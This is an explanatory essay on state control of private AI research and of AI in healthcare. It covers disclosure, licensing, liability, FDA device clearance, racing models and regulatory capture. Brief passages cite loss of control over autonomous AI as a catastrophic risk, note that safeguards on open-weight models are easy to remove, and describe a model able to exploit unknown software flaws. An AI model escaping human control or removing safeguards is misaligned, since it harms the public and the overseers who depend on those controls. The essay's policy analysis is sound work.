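# Should Governments Control Private AI Research and Its Use in Healthcare?

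## What it means for a government to control AI

State control of artificial intelligence (AI) is any binding power a government holds over how AI systems are built, released or used. It ranges from a duty to disclose information, the mildest form, to public ownership of an AI company, the most severe. Private companies build the most capable systems, which other organisations then use in hospitals, banks and public offices. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models.

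Suppose a company trains a model that can converse on almost any subject, then puts it on sale. A diabetes clinic buys access and sets it up to advise patients on their insulin between appointments. A government could step in when the company trains the model, when the company releases it, or when the clinic uses it with patients.

### Research, release and use

Nobody outside the company has used the model during training, so restricting training restricts what scientists may investigate. This raises a concern about freedom of inquiry that a rule about selling a product does not. *Taking control* (2023), a set of policy proposals on extinction risk, would nonetheless prohibit development above a threshold of computing power unless the developer first offers evidence of safety.

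Governments could conceivably control the development of leading AI systems because it takes so many resources. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, a leading system now costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch. The main stage of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and a government may be able to find an operation that big. But developers can now spread training over several data centres. They can also use distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation cannot by itself advance the most capable systems, because it needs a strong model to copy from, but it lets people with far less money build models with advanced abilities.

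Controlling a model's release affects both commerce and security. A ban costs the company revenue, while a public launch gives the model to everyone, including criminals and foreign intelligence services. The company can alter or withdraw the model later if it keeps it on its own servers and sells access, but not if it publishes the weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine the model's outputs). Nobody can recall an open-weight model, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, and its safeguards are easier to remove. Borders give little protection because people can "trivially" move a model from one jurisdiction to another, according to *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025).

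Release also doesn't clearly mark when a model's use begins, because developers run models inside their own companies before releasing them. Outsiders know little about what the models do there, and a rule that begins at release doesn't cover this internal use.

Once the clinic is using the model, a particular patient may come to harm, and some authority usually has the job of preventing it. The relevant facts are local. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model used by a bank. Its developer can document known biases in the training data, but probably cannot predict how the risks of using the model in Frankfurt differ from those in London. A developer also cannot know whether the clinic's patients are mostly frail, or whether a nurse reads the messages before they go out. But controlling use misses harm that occurs outside supervised settings, such as when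 somebody uses a model to break into the clinic's computers without seeking a health regulator's approval.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, describe the choice between regulating models and regulating uses as the key debate in frontier AI policy. They reject both options and propose regulating the large developers themselves. A developer's duties would then apply throughout training, internal use and release, so regulators would not have to decide exactly when research becomes use. This approach would do little, however, about a clinic that uses AI carelessly.

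### From disclosure to public ownership

At any of these points a government can press lightly or hard. Talk of "nationalising" AI hides this, as The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues, because seizure of a company is only the outer edge of a long continuum. Running roughly from weakest to strongest, the forms of control are these:

1. Disclosure: the company must tell the government or the public about its work. A US executive order of 2023 required developers of powerful models to share the results of their safety tests with the federal government.
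2. Incident reporting: the company must report failures. If the clinic's software tells a patient to take ten times the right dose, the maker has a fixed number of days to notify a regulator.
3. Liability: a court can make the company pay for harm. The patient sues and wins damages.
4. Outside audit: independent inspectors examine the company's records and practices. A bipartisan framework from US senators Blumenthal and Hawley would let regulators audit companies that seek a licence, as *Certified Safe* (2024), a study of approval rules for frontier AI, recounts.
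5. Binding standards: every company must meet stated requirements, though no official checks each product in advance. A law might oblige all frontier developers to protect their model weights from theft to a set level.
6. Licensing: the law forbids an activity or product until a government body approves it. A drug company cannot sell a new medicine before the regulator has agreed.
7. Power to halt: the government can order a company to stop. In June 2026 the US government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, a model from the American developer Anthropic.
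8. Public ownership: the state owns the developer, wholly or in part. The US government has already taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and The Cairo Review notes President Trump's interest in similar stakes in AI companies.

This order from mild to severe is only rough. Heavy damages in court can change a company's behaviour more than an unenforced standard, and a licence is only as strict as its conditions. A minority shareholding may give a government less influence than a good audit would. Governments also do not get the mild forms working well before they adopt the severe ones. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2026) reviewed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

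Voluntary cooperation falls outside the definition because a company can refuse it without breaking the law. In practice, it is hard to distinguish from control. American developers have voluntarily let government scientists evaluate their models, and The Cairo Review cites reports that several AI executives now believe officials expect early access to new models, regardless of official policy. A company that needs the government's help with contracts, chips and electricity may not feel free to refuse.

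### How a general model becomes a medical product

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the making of an AI product into six stages, which different companies may carry out. Developers first collect and clean vast amounts of text, images and other material. In pre-training, they feed this material to a neural network, a web of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. Whenever the network makes an error, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of those connections, which are the weights mentioned above. After an enormous number of adjustments, the developer has a base model that contains broad information but is not specialized for any particular task.

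Post-training then adapts the base model to its intended use. Developers may train it further on specialised examples, such as a large collection of radiological images, or reward the outputs that people prefer and penalise the others. In the next stage, integration, a company combines the model with other software, such as a chat window, filters that block harmful content, and a connection to patient records. The result is a system, and the difference between a model and a system has legal consequences. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with an interface and web access. The last two stages are deployment and the monitoring and updating that follow it.

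UpDoc, an American app for adults with type 2 diabetes, is a real product similar to the imaginary clinic. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices in the United States, describes it in its *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*. A clinician first sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target blood sugar and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient then reports blood sugar, meals and symptoms by voice or text, and software computes each instruction from the clinician's settings.

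Innolitics, a consultancy that guides firms through FDA clearance, infers in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) that the device uses a language model to conduct the conversation and turn it into structured data, and fixed code to do the arithmetic. If so, the main danger is that the model extracts the wrong blood sugar reading from what the patient said, rather than that it invents a dose.

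Outsiders have difficulty identifying the model underlying UpDoc's product. Press reports in 2024 named OpenAI's GPT-4 and models from Google, but the FDA's public record lists none. UpDoc advertises the product as the first cleared device with patient-facing language models, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). UpDoc announced this in June 2026, but Innolitics could not establish at the time whether the announcement referred to the December 2025 clearance or a newer one.

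Whether a medical regulator can regulate a product depends on the product's intended use. FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) explains that developers generally do not intend their general-purpose models (often called foundation models) as medical devices. Other companies adapt these models into products that may well be devices. Similarly, under European law, a general tool such as ChatGPT does not become a medical device merely because someone uses it for medicine, according to *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology*.

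Device regulation leaves a gap when people use general models for clinical decisions. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* observes that providers say these models should not be used this way, yet the public increasingly does so. A device regulator has probably examined a product sold for insulin management, but a doctor can put the same question to a general chatbot that no device regulator has examined for that purpose.

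Generative AI, which produces open-ended output such as text, can also perform a regulated function by mistake. The FDA gives the example of software meant only to summarise a consultation. If the software "hallucinates", or produces false content, the summary may contain a diagnosis that the doctor never made.

So the device maker is responsible for an AI model that it did not build and may not be able to inspect. It may struggle to learn how the developer built the model or what data went into it. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that sets no policy, invited comment on this problem in August 2026. One idea in the paper is a voluntary file in which the model's developer gives confidential information directly to the FDA. A lawyer in Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026)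 compares this to the maker of a gel capsule, who might keep the recipe from the drug company but would have to show it to the regulator.

Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) stresses that such a file would not clear the model for any medical use. The FDA still reviews the finished device, and Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) confirms that the device's manufacturer must carry out the evaluation.

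The case for two supervisors is that each would check for different dangers. A medical regulator checks whether a product is safe for its intended patients. It has no particular reason to check whether the underlying model could also help someone write malicious software or grow a pathogen, and a body that tests models for those dangers would not learn whether the product is safe in a clinic. The difficulty is deciding where one supervisor's responsibilities end and the other's begin. The European Union places separate duties on providers of general-purpose models and providers of high-risk systems, but *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) finds that the rules never clearly define a model. A company that retrains someone else's model for medical work may therefore not know which duties it has.

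### Who has to prove what

The side that bears the burden of proof must produce the evidence, and it loses if there isn't enough. Evidence about AI is often insufficient, so the procedural choice of who bears the burden can decide the outcome.

Under licensing, the burden is on the developer to obtain permission before it proceeds. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) compares this to the rules for air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. It distinguishes a licence to deploy a frontier model widely from a licence to develop one at all, and notes that the first is closer to licensing in other industries. It concluded that licensing might burden developers out of proportion to the risk of 2023's models, but that more dangerous models could justify it. *Certified Safe* cites Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who told the US Senate that the company supported licensing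 requirements with risk assessments before deployment.

The opposite arrangement lets a company continue until someone else, usually the state, shows a danger. *Taking control* criticizes developers' own safety policies for working this way when they rely on tests for dangerous capabilities, because the company may keep building larger models until a test finds one. *Affirmative safety* (2024) describes an alternative in which regulators could require positive evidence that developers understand how their systems work and that safeguards keep certain risks below an acceptable level, rather than accepting a lack of evidence of danger.

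*Taking control* acknowledges that AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety. A strict rule requiring developers to prove a frontier model safe would therefore amount to a ban until the science improves. Some supporters would welcome that, but they should defend it as a ban rather than as a demanding safety inspection.

How much proof a regulator requires matters as much as who must provide it, and the burden can be light. UpDoc's maker had to satisfy the FDA before selling its app, but the FDA summary lists no clinical studies. The company supplied usability studies and software documentation, and showed that the app was substantially equivalent to an insulin-dosing system already on the market.

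Liability puts the burden on injured patients, who typically have to show after the harm that something went wrong and that it caused their injury. This is hard when the inner workings of models remain poorly understood and two or three companies hold the relevant records. The advantage is that harmless products reach the people who need them without waiting for official approval.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" that underlies all of this. Governments that act early may impose useless or harmful rules, and governments that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. A burden of proof determines what happens while the evidence is inconclusive, but it does not resolve the dilemma.

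### Catastrophic and existential risk

A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm, such as mass deaths, that humanity would survive. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. Many writers do not distinguish between the two. The World Internet Conference, for example, uses a single category for widespread, hard-to-reverse harms that might threaten humanity's long-term survival. Its main examples include loss of control over highly autonomous systems.

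The distinction between catastrophe and extinction matters when choosing a form of control. Survivors of a catastrophe can investigate, sue and rewrite the rules, but extinction leaves nobody to do so. Liability therefore cannot remedy extinction, and incident reporting helps prevent it only if smaller failures give warning first. Most medical errors do far less harm. A wrong insulin dose may kill one patient, and a fault in a popular product might injure thousands before anyone notices. These harms are serious enough to justify regulation even if AI poses no risk of extinction.

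### Who holds these powers now

In late 2026 companies still decide what to train and, mostly, what to release. A few jurisdictions have begun to turn frontier developers' safety practices into legal duties. In the United States, the FDA decides whether medical devices may be sold and courts hear injury claims, but authority over the release of frontier models is unsettled. In the Fable 5 dispute, cloud providers, developers, intelligence agencies and the White House appear to have improvised a procedure, according to The Cairo Review. The European Union regulates AI and medical devices under separate sets of rules. China's government has more ways to pressure its companies, including model registration, data rules and the allocation of computing power, so it has less need to seize them.

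## The arguments for state control

People who want governments to control AI mainly argue that developers do not bear all the harm they risk causing, that competition puts cautious developers at a disadvantage, that buyers cannot tell good products from bad, and that nobody can undo or compensate for some kinds of harm. Each of these four arguments supports a different kind of control, and none directly justifies licensing.

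### Harm to third parties

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. The argument from externalities has three premises:

1. A developer decides for itself whether to release a model.
2. If the model causes a disaster, most of the loss falls on other people.
3. A profit-seeking developer counts only the gains and losses that reach it.

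On this argument, developers will make some releases that can be expected to do more harm than good, unless someone else can block them or change the consequences for the developers.

Suppose releasing an AI model would earn its developer $20 billion and give everyone else benefits worth $30 billion, but carry a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, so society should expect a net loss of $50 billion. But the company can lose at most its own value of $1 trillion, so its expected loss is only $1 billion. It therefore releases the model, expecting a net gain of $19 billion.

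Liability would not deter the company. A court could order it to pay for all the damage, but the first trillion would bankrupt it, so the other 99 trillion would not affect its decision. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) proves that someone who might cause more harm than they can pay for treats the liability as equal to their assets, and so takes too many risks and too little care.

A safeguard that halved the risk in this example would be worth 50 billion dollars to society. Under strict liability, where the company pays no matter how careful it was, the safeguard would save the company half a billion dollars. Shavell showed that a negligence rule gives a stronger incentive, because a company that takes proper care owes nothing. If courts counted the safeguard as proper care, installing it would save the company 1 billion dollars, only a fiftieth of its value to society.

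Compulsory insurance would work if insurers could sell enough of it, but *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) puts the limit of commercial cover at about 20 billion dollars for one company. A fair premium for 100 trillion dollars of cover against the hypothetical disaster would be 100 billion, which no company would pay to earn 20 billion. The fair premium for 20 billion dollars of cover is only 20 million, which the company would hardly notice.

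Trout, who works for an AI insurer, doubts that a lack of assets is the main problem, and guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would act much the same if their companies had to hold 20 billion dollars in cash. Trout supports compulsory insurance because insurers would set minimum safeguards and pay for safety research. This depends on insurers being able to see what developers do. If they can't, Shavell's model implies that insured companies may take even less care.

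Other proposals would increase the money available to cover damages. One, on Oxford Law Blogs (2025), would make frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them cannot pay for. With five companies like the one in the example, the industry could lose 5 trillion dollars, an expected loss of 5 billion, so the release would still be profitable. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, and CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes a federal backstop for losses that private insurers cannot absorb. But 100 trillion dollars is roughly a year's output of the world economy, and it is hard to see who could guarantee a payment that large.

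A tax does better because the government collects it before any disaster. The developer ignores 99 billion dollars of expected harm to others and 30 billion of benefits to them. A tax equal to the difference, 69 billion, would turn the developer's expected gain of 19 billion into a loss of 50 billion, the same as society's, and the developer would cancel the release. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout proposes a similar scheme in which developers would have to buy an indemnity from the government, at a fee based on risk estimates from surveys of experts. So in principle a government can correct the externality without requiring licenses.

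To set the tax, the government would have to know the probability of a catastrophe. The hypothetical release breaks even for society at a risk of 1 in 2,000 and is worth 40 billion dollars at 1 in 10,000, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the risk. A licensing body would not know the probability either, but it could refuse approval until a developer had run certain tests or secured its model weights, and officials can check those things without putting a price on the remaining risk. It could also stop a company that would rather pay the tax and go ahead.

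The third premise does not describe every company. In 2026 Anthropic chose not to release Claude Mythos Preview widely because the model could find and exploit previously unknown software flaws. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* accepts that the choice was reasonable, but objects that no regulator could have required it and that the next company may choose differently.

### Competition that punishes caution

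One argument for state control is that competition discourages developers from taking precautions. If the first developer to succeed gains a large reward, and precautions take time, then a developer that takes more precautions than its rivals will probably lose to them. Each developer therefore takes fewer precautions than it would like. They might all prefer a common rule, but they cannot impose one on each other, so the argument concludes that a government should.

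*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this into a simple model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

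A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, even its own. A team that cuts its safety a little improves its chance of beating its rivals, but it also raises the chance of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which with n teams is one case in n. Teams stop cutting when these two effects balance, at s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if that number is above 1. Adding teams lowers safety because each team is less likely to win anyway, and so has less to lose by taking risks.

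Knowledge changes the calculation. When teams know only their own capability, the strong ones can afford precautions and the weak ones gamble. When everybody's capability is public, the leader looks at the runner-up and cuts its safety if the gap is small. With μ set at 2 and enmity at 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
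|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

There are exceptions. If capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams reduces the danger, because a weak team that takes big risks is less likely to win. If enmity is low and capability matters little relative to risk-taking, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own.

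The model does not include a government. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams, though mergers would concentrate power. Disclosure rules could also backfire, since in the model, telling rivals how close they are can make the race more dangerous.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach the opposite conclusion, that secrecy makes mutual restraint harder to sustain. In their model, two firms watch each other and adjust their speed over time rather than choosing once, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety. A firm that can hide its progress can build up a lead before its rival responds. This setup seems closer to the real industry, where developers follow one another's models for years, and the result supports making internal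 capabilities visible.

The same model weakens the case for compulsion, because racing is no longer an equilibrium when the risk of disaster is high enough, even without a government. When the risk is low, both firms race, and at intermediate levels they may either race or hold back. But the firms count only their own lost profits and ignore the externality, so a risk too small to restrain them could still be far too large for everyone else.

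*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates what a common rule might achieve under one set of assumptions. Without the rule, three racing laboratories would take 18 months to get from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Limiting the share of computing power they spend on research would extend this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. Requiring each laboratory to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, with no limit on speed, would lower the chance only to 54%. Restraint by one laboratory would achieve much less than the common rule, because its rivals would slow down only partly.

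These figures illustrate an argument rather than measure a danger, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario, then fitted the strength of competition so that the laboratories would race at the assumed speed. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides a little evidence about behaviour. People playing a race game chose unsafe development more readily when they were behind, but they were not running companies with lawyers and reputations.

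Competition can also improve safety when customers notice how safe a product is. Chatbots that invent facts lose business, so Trout expects developers to work hard on that problem and to neglect rare catastrophes, which hardly affect sales. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a language model supplier and several competing firms that build products on its model. Competition generally pushes those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The supplier may invest too little, because it doesn't receive the full value of its safety work.

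### Buyers who cannot judge quality

The benefits of competition depend on customers being able to recognise a safer product, which patients often cannot do. Supporters of state control argue that testing and careful design cost money, but a maker gains nothing from quality its buyers can't see, so a careless maker can charge less and take the market. They conclude that somebody with the means to find out which products are safe should do it for patients.

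If one app that advises diabetics on insulin gave a dangerous instruction once in 10,000 messages and another did so once in 1,000, patients would struggle to tell from their own experience which was safer. A patient who sends three messages a day sends about 1,100 in a year. At that rate, roughly a third of the worse app's users would receive no dangerous instruction in a year, while about a tenth of the better app's users would receive at least one. Patients might also not recognise a dangerous instruction, because blood sugar rises and falls for many other reasons. An examiner with a year's records from 1,000 users of each app would expect about 1,100 dangerous instructions from the worse app and 110 from the better one.

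Doctors and hospitals choose many products on patients' behalf. They know far more about medicine than patients do, but not necessarily more about the software. According to Trout, ordinary users can fairly easily compare how often chatbots make things up, but business customers have more trouble judging what an AI system will do across a whole organisation, because the systems are complex, their training data is hidden and they change quickly. A hospital buying software has the same difficulty. It may also save money by using an app whose errors harm its patients.

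Injured patients could sue, but they would first have to learn that the software was at fault. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four factors for choosing between lawsuits and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether victims are likely to sue, and what each system costs to run. Shavell concludes that activities with significant health hazards should face direct regulation. For medical AI, however, the first factor favors lawsuits, since the maker usually understands its product better than an official does.

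A government could take milder steps than requiring approval before sale, such as making companies publish error rates or leaving independent certifiers or insurers to vouch for products. Approval makes more sense where patients cannot use the published information, or where many would be hurt before an error rate became known. Requiring approval also helps only if the regulator demands the missing evidence, and the FDA's summary for UpDoc lists no clinical studies. The argument is about protecting people who use a product, so it does not justify controlling the training of a frontier model before any patient uses it.

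### Harm that cannot be undone

Courts and regulators usually learn from mistakes. After someone is hurt, the injurer pays and the rules improve. This comes too late if the harm is permanent or too large for anyone to pay for, so a society should be willing to give up some benefits to avoid such harms. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that a system that killed a million people would bankrupt its maker and exhaust any plausible insurance policy.

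*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector chooses when to switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at first whether the new technology will lead to a disaster. If it does, some sectors that have adopted it cannot switch back, and the damage is greater the more capable the technology has become.

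In the numerical example, the chance that the technology is of the disastrous kind starts at 20%. If it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, and a sector using the technology at that point has a 50% chance of being unable to abandon it. Each year without a disaster is mild evidence that the technology is safe, so by Bayes' rule the 20% falls to about 8% after 20 such years and about 3% after 40.

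A sector should switch to AI when the extra output it would gain now exceeds the expected loss from a disaster. That loss is the chance of a disaster at that moment, multiplied by the chance that the sector can't switch back and by the value of everything lost afterwards. Waiting lets the sector stay out if it learns that AI is dangerous. As years pass without a disaster, the expected loss tends to shrink and the gain from switching grows, so adoption starts slowly and speeds up later.

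Under Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, the safest sectors should adopt a new technology first. Suppose the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%. A sector where a disaster would do damage equal to the sector's output should switch after about 18 years, and one where the damage would be five times output should switch after about 43. If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year instead, the first sector should switch sooner, after about 9 years, but the second should wait longer, about 59 years. Faster progress makes an irreversible disaster worse, and it also makes a delay matter less relative to the large future gains.

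Private firms switch too early in this model because they count only part of the damage. They may also switch in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of social media, where AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. Separate taxes for each sector would fix both problems, but they require detailed knowledge of the damage. A single tax on every sector can slow adoption but cannot change its order. Barring the most dangerous sectors from switching until a set date, while leaving the rest free, can improve on no regulation.

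This is the best theoretical case for starting with limits in sensitive sectors, but it doesn't settle whether healthcare is one of them. That depends on how hard the damage is to reverse and how much of it falls on people other than the adopter. A clinic can withdraw a faulty insulin app in a day, but it can't undo the injuries the app has already caused. Withdrawing the app would be much harder if the clinic's staff had lost the skill of adjusting doses themselves.

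The result also assumes that people learn about the technology's dangers at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it. Acemoglu and Lensman admit that early use might teach people more about them, which would favour trying the technology in a few places. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* argues for more small experiments, to find harms while they can still be limited, and no pause in development. That seems right for medical software, where a trial can involve a few hundred patients, but it is much less reassuring for a model whose weights anyone could copy after a single leak.

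### From argument to law

*Frontier AI Regulation*, whose 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, was an early attempt to turn such worries into a plan for regulation. It starts from three technical problems. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, sometimes after release, when users find new ways to prompt a model or connect it to other tools. Developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a released model. Models can also spread beyond their developers' control. In 2023 Meta gave selected researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and within about a week people had posted them on public websites.

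The programme has three parts, each dependent on the one before. Experts from industry, universities and civil society would first write safety standards, such as requiring developers to assess a model's dangers before release and let outsiders examine it. Regulators would then need to monitor developers through mandatory reports, audits and protection for whistleblowers. Finally, a government could enforce the standards with fines or, for the most dangerous work, licences. *Frontier AI Regulation* extends the case for licensing to the development of models, because thieves can steal a model before its release. It compares such licensing with American rules that require laboratories to register before handling certain dangerous pathogens.

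It also warned that hasty rules could lock in a poor understanding of the technology, burden safety research and strengthen established companies. In 2023, it said that released models did not yet appear to have abilities that posed severe risks to public safety. Mythos makes that claim much harder to defend in 2026, and reports that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos support the concern about theft.

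Just Security concludes from the Mythos case that governments should license training runs above a set amount of computing power, test models before release and have the power to pause a release. It defends this last power by arguing that companies could still train and refine models freely, but its licensing proposal would limit that freedom for large training runs.

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a campaign group's brief, goes further. It would require separate licences for large training runs, for big data centres and for applications built on licensed models. It would also ban AI systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks or that improve other AI systems. The ban would apply even if a developer proved its model safe. Of the four arguments, only the one from irreversible harm comes close to supporting the ban, and only if the chance of extinction,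 which experts dispute, is large enough to outweigh what people would give up.

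## The arguments against state control

Opponents of state control doubt that governments would use it well. Officials may understand too little, favour the wrong companies, keep good products from patients or abuse the power they gain. Strict rules may also slow only the developers that obey them, and restrict what people can say and study. Few opponents think AI is harmless, and most would accept milder powers such as mandatory disclosure.

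### Regulators know less than developers

A regulator sees only what a developer hands over, while the developer has the model, the records of its training and the people who built it. The regulator must also write rules for models that nobody has built yet, and such rules can quickly become outdated. For example, SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) points out that the Chinese company DeepSeek had a state-of-the-art model by January 2025, and had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model it was built on.

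The bill also set a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations in training. But OpenAI's o1, released the month of the veto, performs better when it spends longer computing each answer, so the amount of computation used in training is a weaker guide to what it can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini, a small version that beat many leading models at coding and mathematics.

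The natural reply is that officials who know too little should learn more. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this perhaps the main task of frontier regulation for now, and it can take little effort. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to each send the government one email every few months. Developers are also often unsure what their own models can do, so leaving the judgement to them does not ensure that it is an informed one. The objection barely applies to disclosure rules, but it is strong against technical thresholds fixed in a statute. It is also fairly strong against licensing, because an official who cannot tell a safe model from a dangerous one has no good basis for approving either.

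### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to favour the interests of the firms it regulates. It can happen without bribery. A rule may be worth billions to a few companies and very little to each member of the public, so the companies send lawyers to every hearing while the public stays away. Regulators also rely on the companies for information and staff. Winter and Bullock report that private pay for AI experts can exceed government salaries by orders of magnitude, and that Britain's AI Security Institute treats hiring researchers from leading developers as a measure of its performance. Such hiring is a sensible way to gain expertise, but some examiners will be judging former colleagues and may hope to work with them again.

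Established companies have the most to gain from licensing. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a company with $50 million would spend 40%. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's chief executive supported licensing before the Senate because he was worried about safety, competitors, or both.

Having fewer competitors could also make AI less safe. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that when many products rely on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all. They compare this to the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If licensing left only two or three suppliers, one flaw could affect a large share of hospitals at once.

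One answer is to exempt small companies, as Ball and Ramakrishnan would by regulating only developers that spend very large sums. This protects start-ups, but the regulator would still face a handful of rich firms with similar interests. Another answer is that without a regulator the companies write their own rules. That is true, but a captured licensing body can be worse than none, because it can keep out competitors as well as treat favoured companies leniently. Public test results and independent auditors seem harder for companies to influence than a private negotiation over a licence.

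### The cost of delay

People who need a useful product go without it while a regulator reviews it. Suppose a new medical tool would save 100 lives a month if it works, and review takes 12 months. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance the tool is harmful and would kill 500 people a month for 24 months before anyone discovered the problem.

If the tool is harmful, review prevents 500 × 24 = 12,000 deaths. The chance of that is 10%, so review prevents 1,200 expected deaths. If the tool is good, the wait leads to 100 × 12 = 1,200 deaths. The chance of that is 90%, so review leads to 1,080 expected deaths. Review therefore saves a net 120 expected lives, but small changes in the assumptions would reverse this result. If the chance of harm were 9%, review would lead to slightly more deaths than it prevented. The calculation also assumes that reviewers catch every harmful tool. If they missed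 15% of them, review would prevent only 1,020 expected deaths, fewer than the 1,080 it leads to.

If hospitals monitor the tool closely enough to discover the harm in 6 months, review prevents only 500 × 6 = 3,000 deaths in the bad case, or 300 in expectation, while the delay still leads to 1,080 expected deaths. Review would then have to finish in little more than three months to be worth the wait.

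Premarket review and postmarket monitoring partly substitute for each other. The sooner a regulator can detect harm after release, the shorter the review it should demand before release. But the regulator has to build the monitoring first, because a promise to monitor doesn't justify a shorter review. Somebody must record which patients the tool affected and what happened to them, compare them with similar patients, and have the authority to withdraw the tool. Monitoring is also of little use where nobody can act on the findings, as with a model whose weights are already public.

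Critics add that officials have a reason to be too slow. People harmed by a tool that officials approved can be identified and may sue, but hardly anyone blames the regulator when a good tool is delayed and patients die of the diseases they already had. Winter and Bullock suspect that overregulation of nuclear power has caused hundreds of thousands of deaths through air pollution. However, approval can speed up adoption because buyers then know what they can trust and what the law allows. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of small drones, whose use grew quickly in the United States after the aviation regulator set clear rules in 2016.

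### A state that controls powerful AI

A government can already tax, arrest and wage war. If it also decides which AI models may exist, it can favour loyal companies, demand changes to a model's political answers, or keep the best systems for its own police and army. Governments have always needed many clerks and soldiers to cooperate, and some of them refuse to carry out abuses. Capable AI could make those people unnecessary. A company might misuse AI too, but a government can stop it, and it is less clear who could stop a government that did the same.

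Winter and Bullock want a more capable state, but because of this worry they leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals. They believe that in 2026 the US government abused powers meant for use against foreign adversaries to punish Anthropic over a contract negotiation.

Even a well-meaning government may find it hard to stop at its first restriction. Kapoor and Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that AI techniques are widely known and competitors catch up within months. In their view, a state that wants to contain dangerous abilities must therefore keep extending its controls, from companies to open-weight models and perhaps to the movement of researchers. They recall that the US government once restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer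 who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

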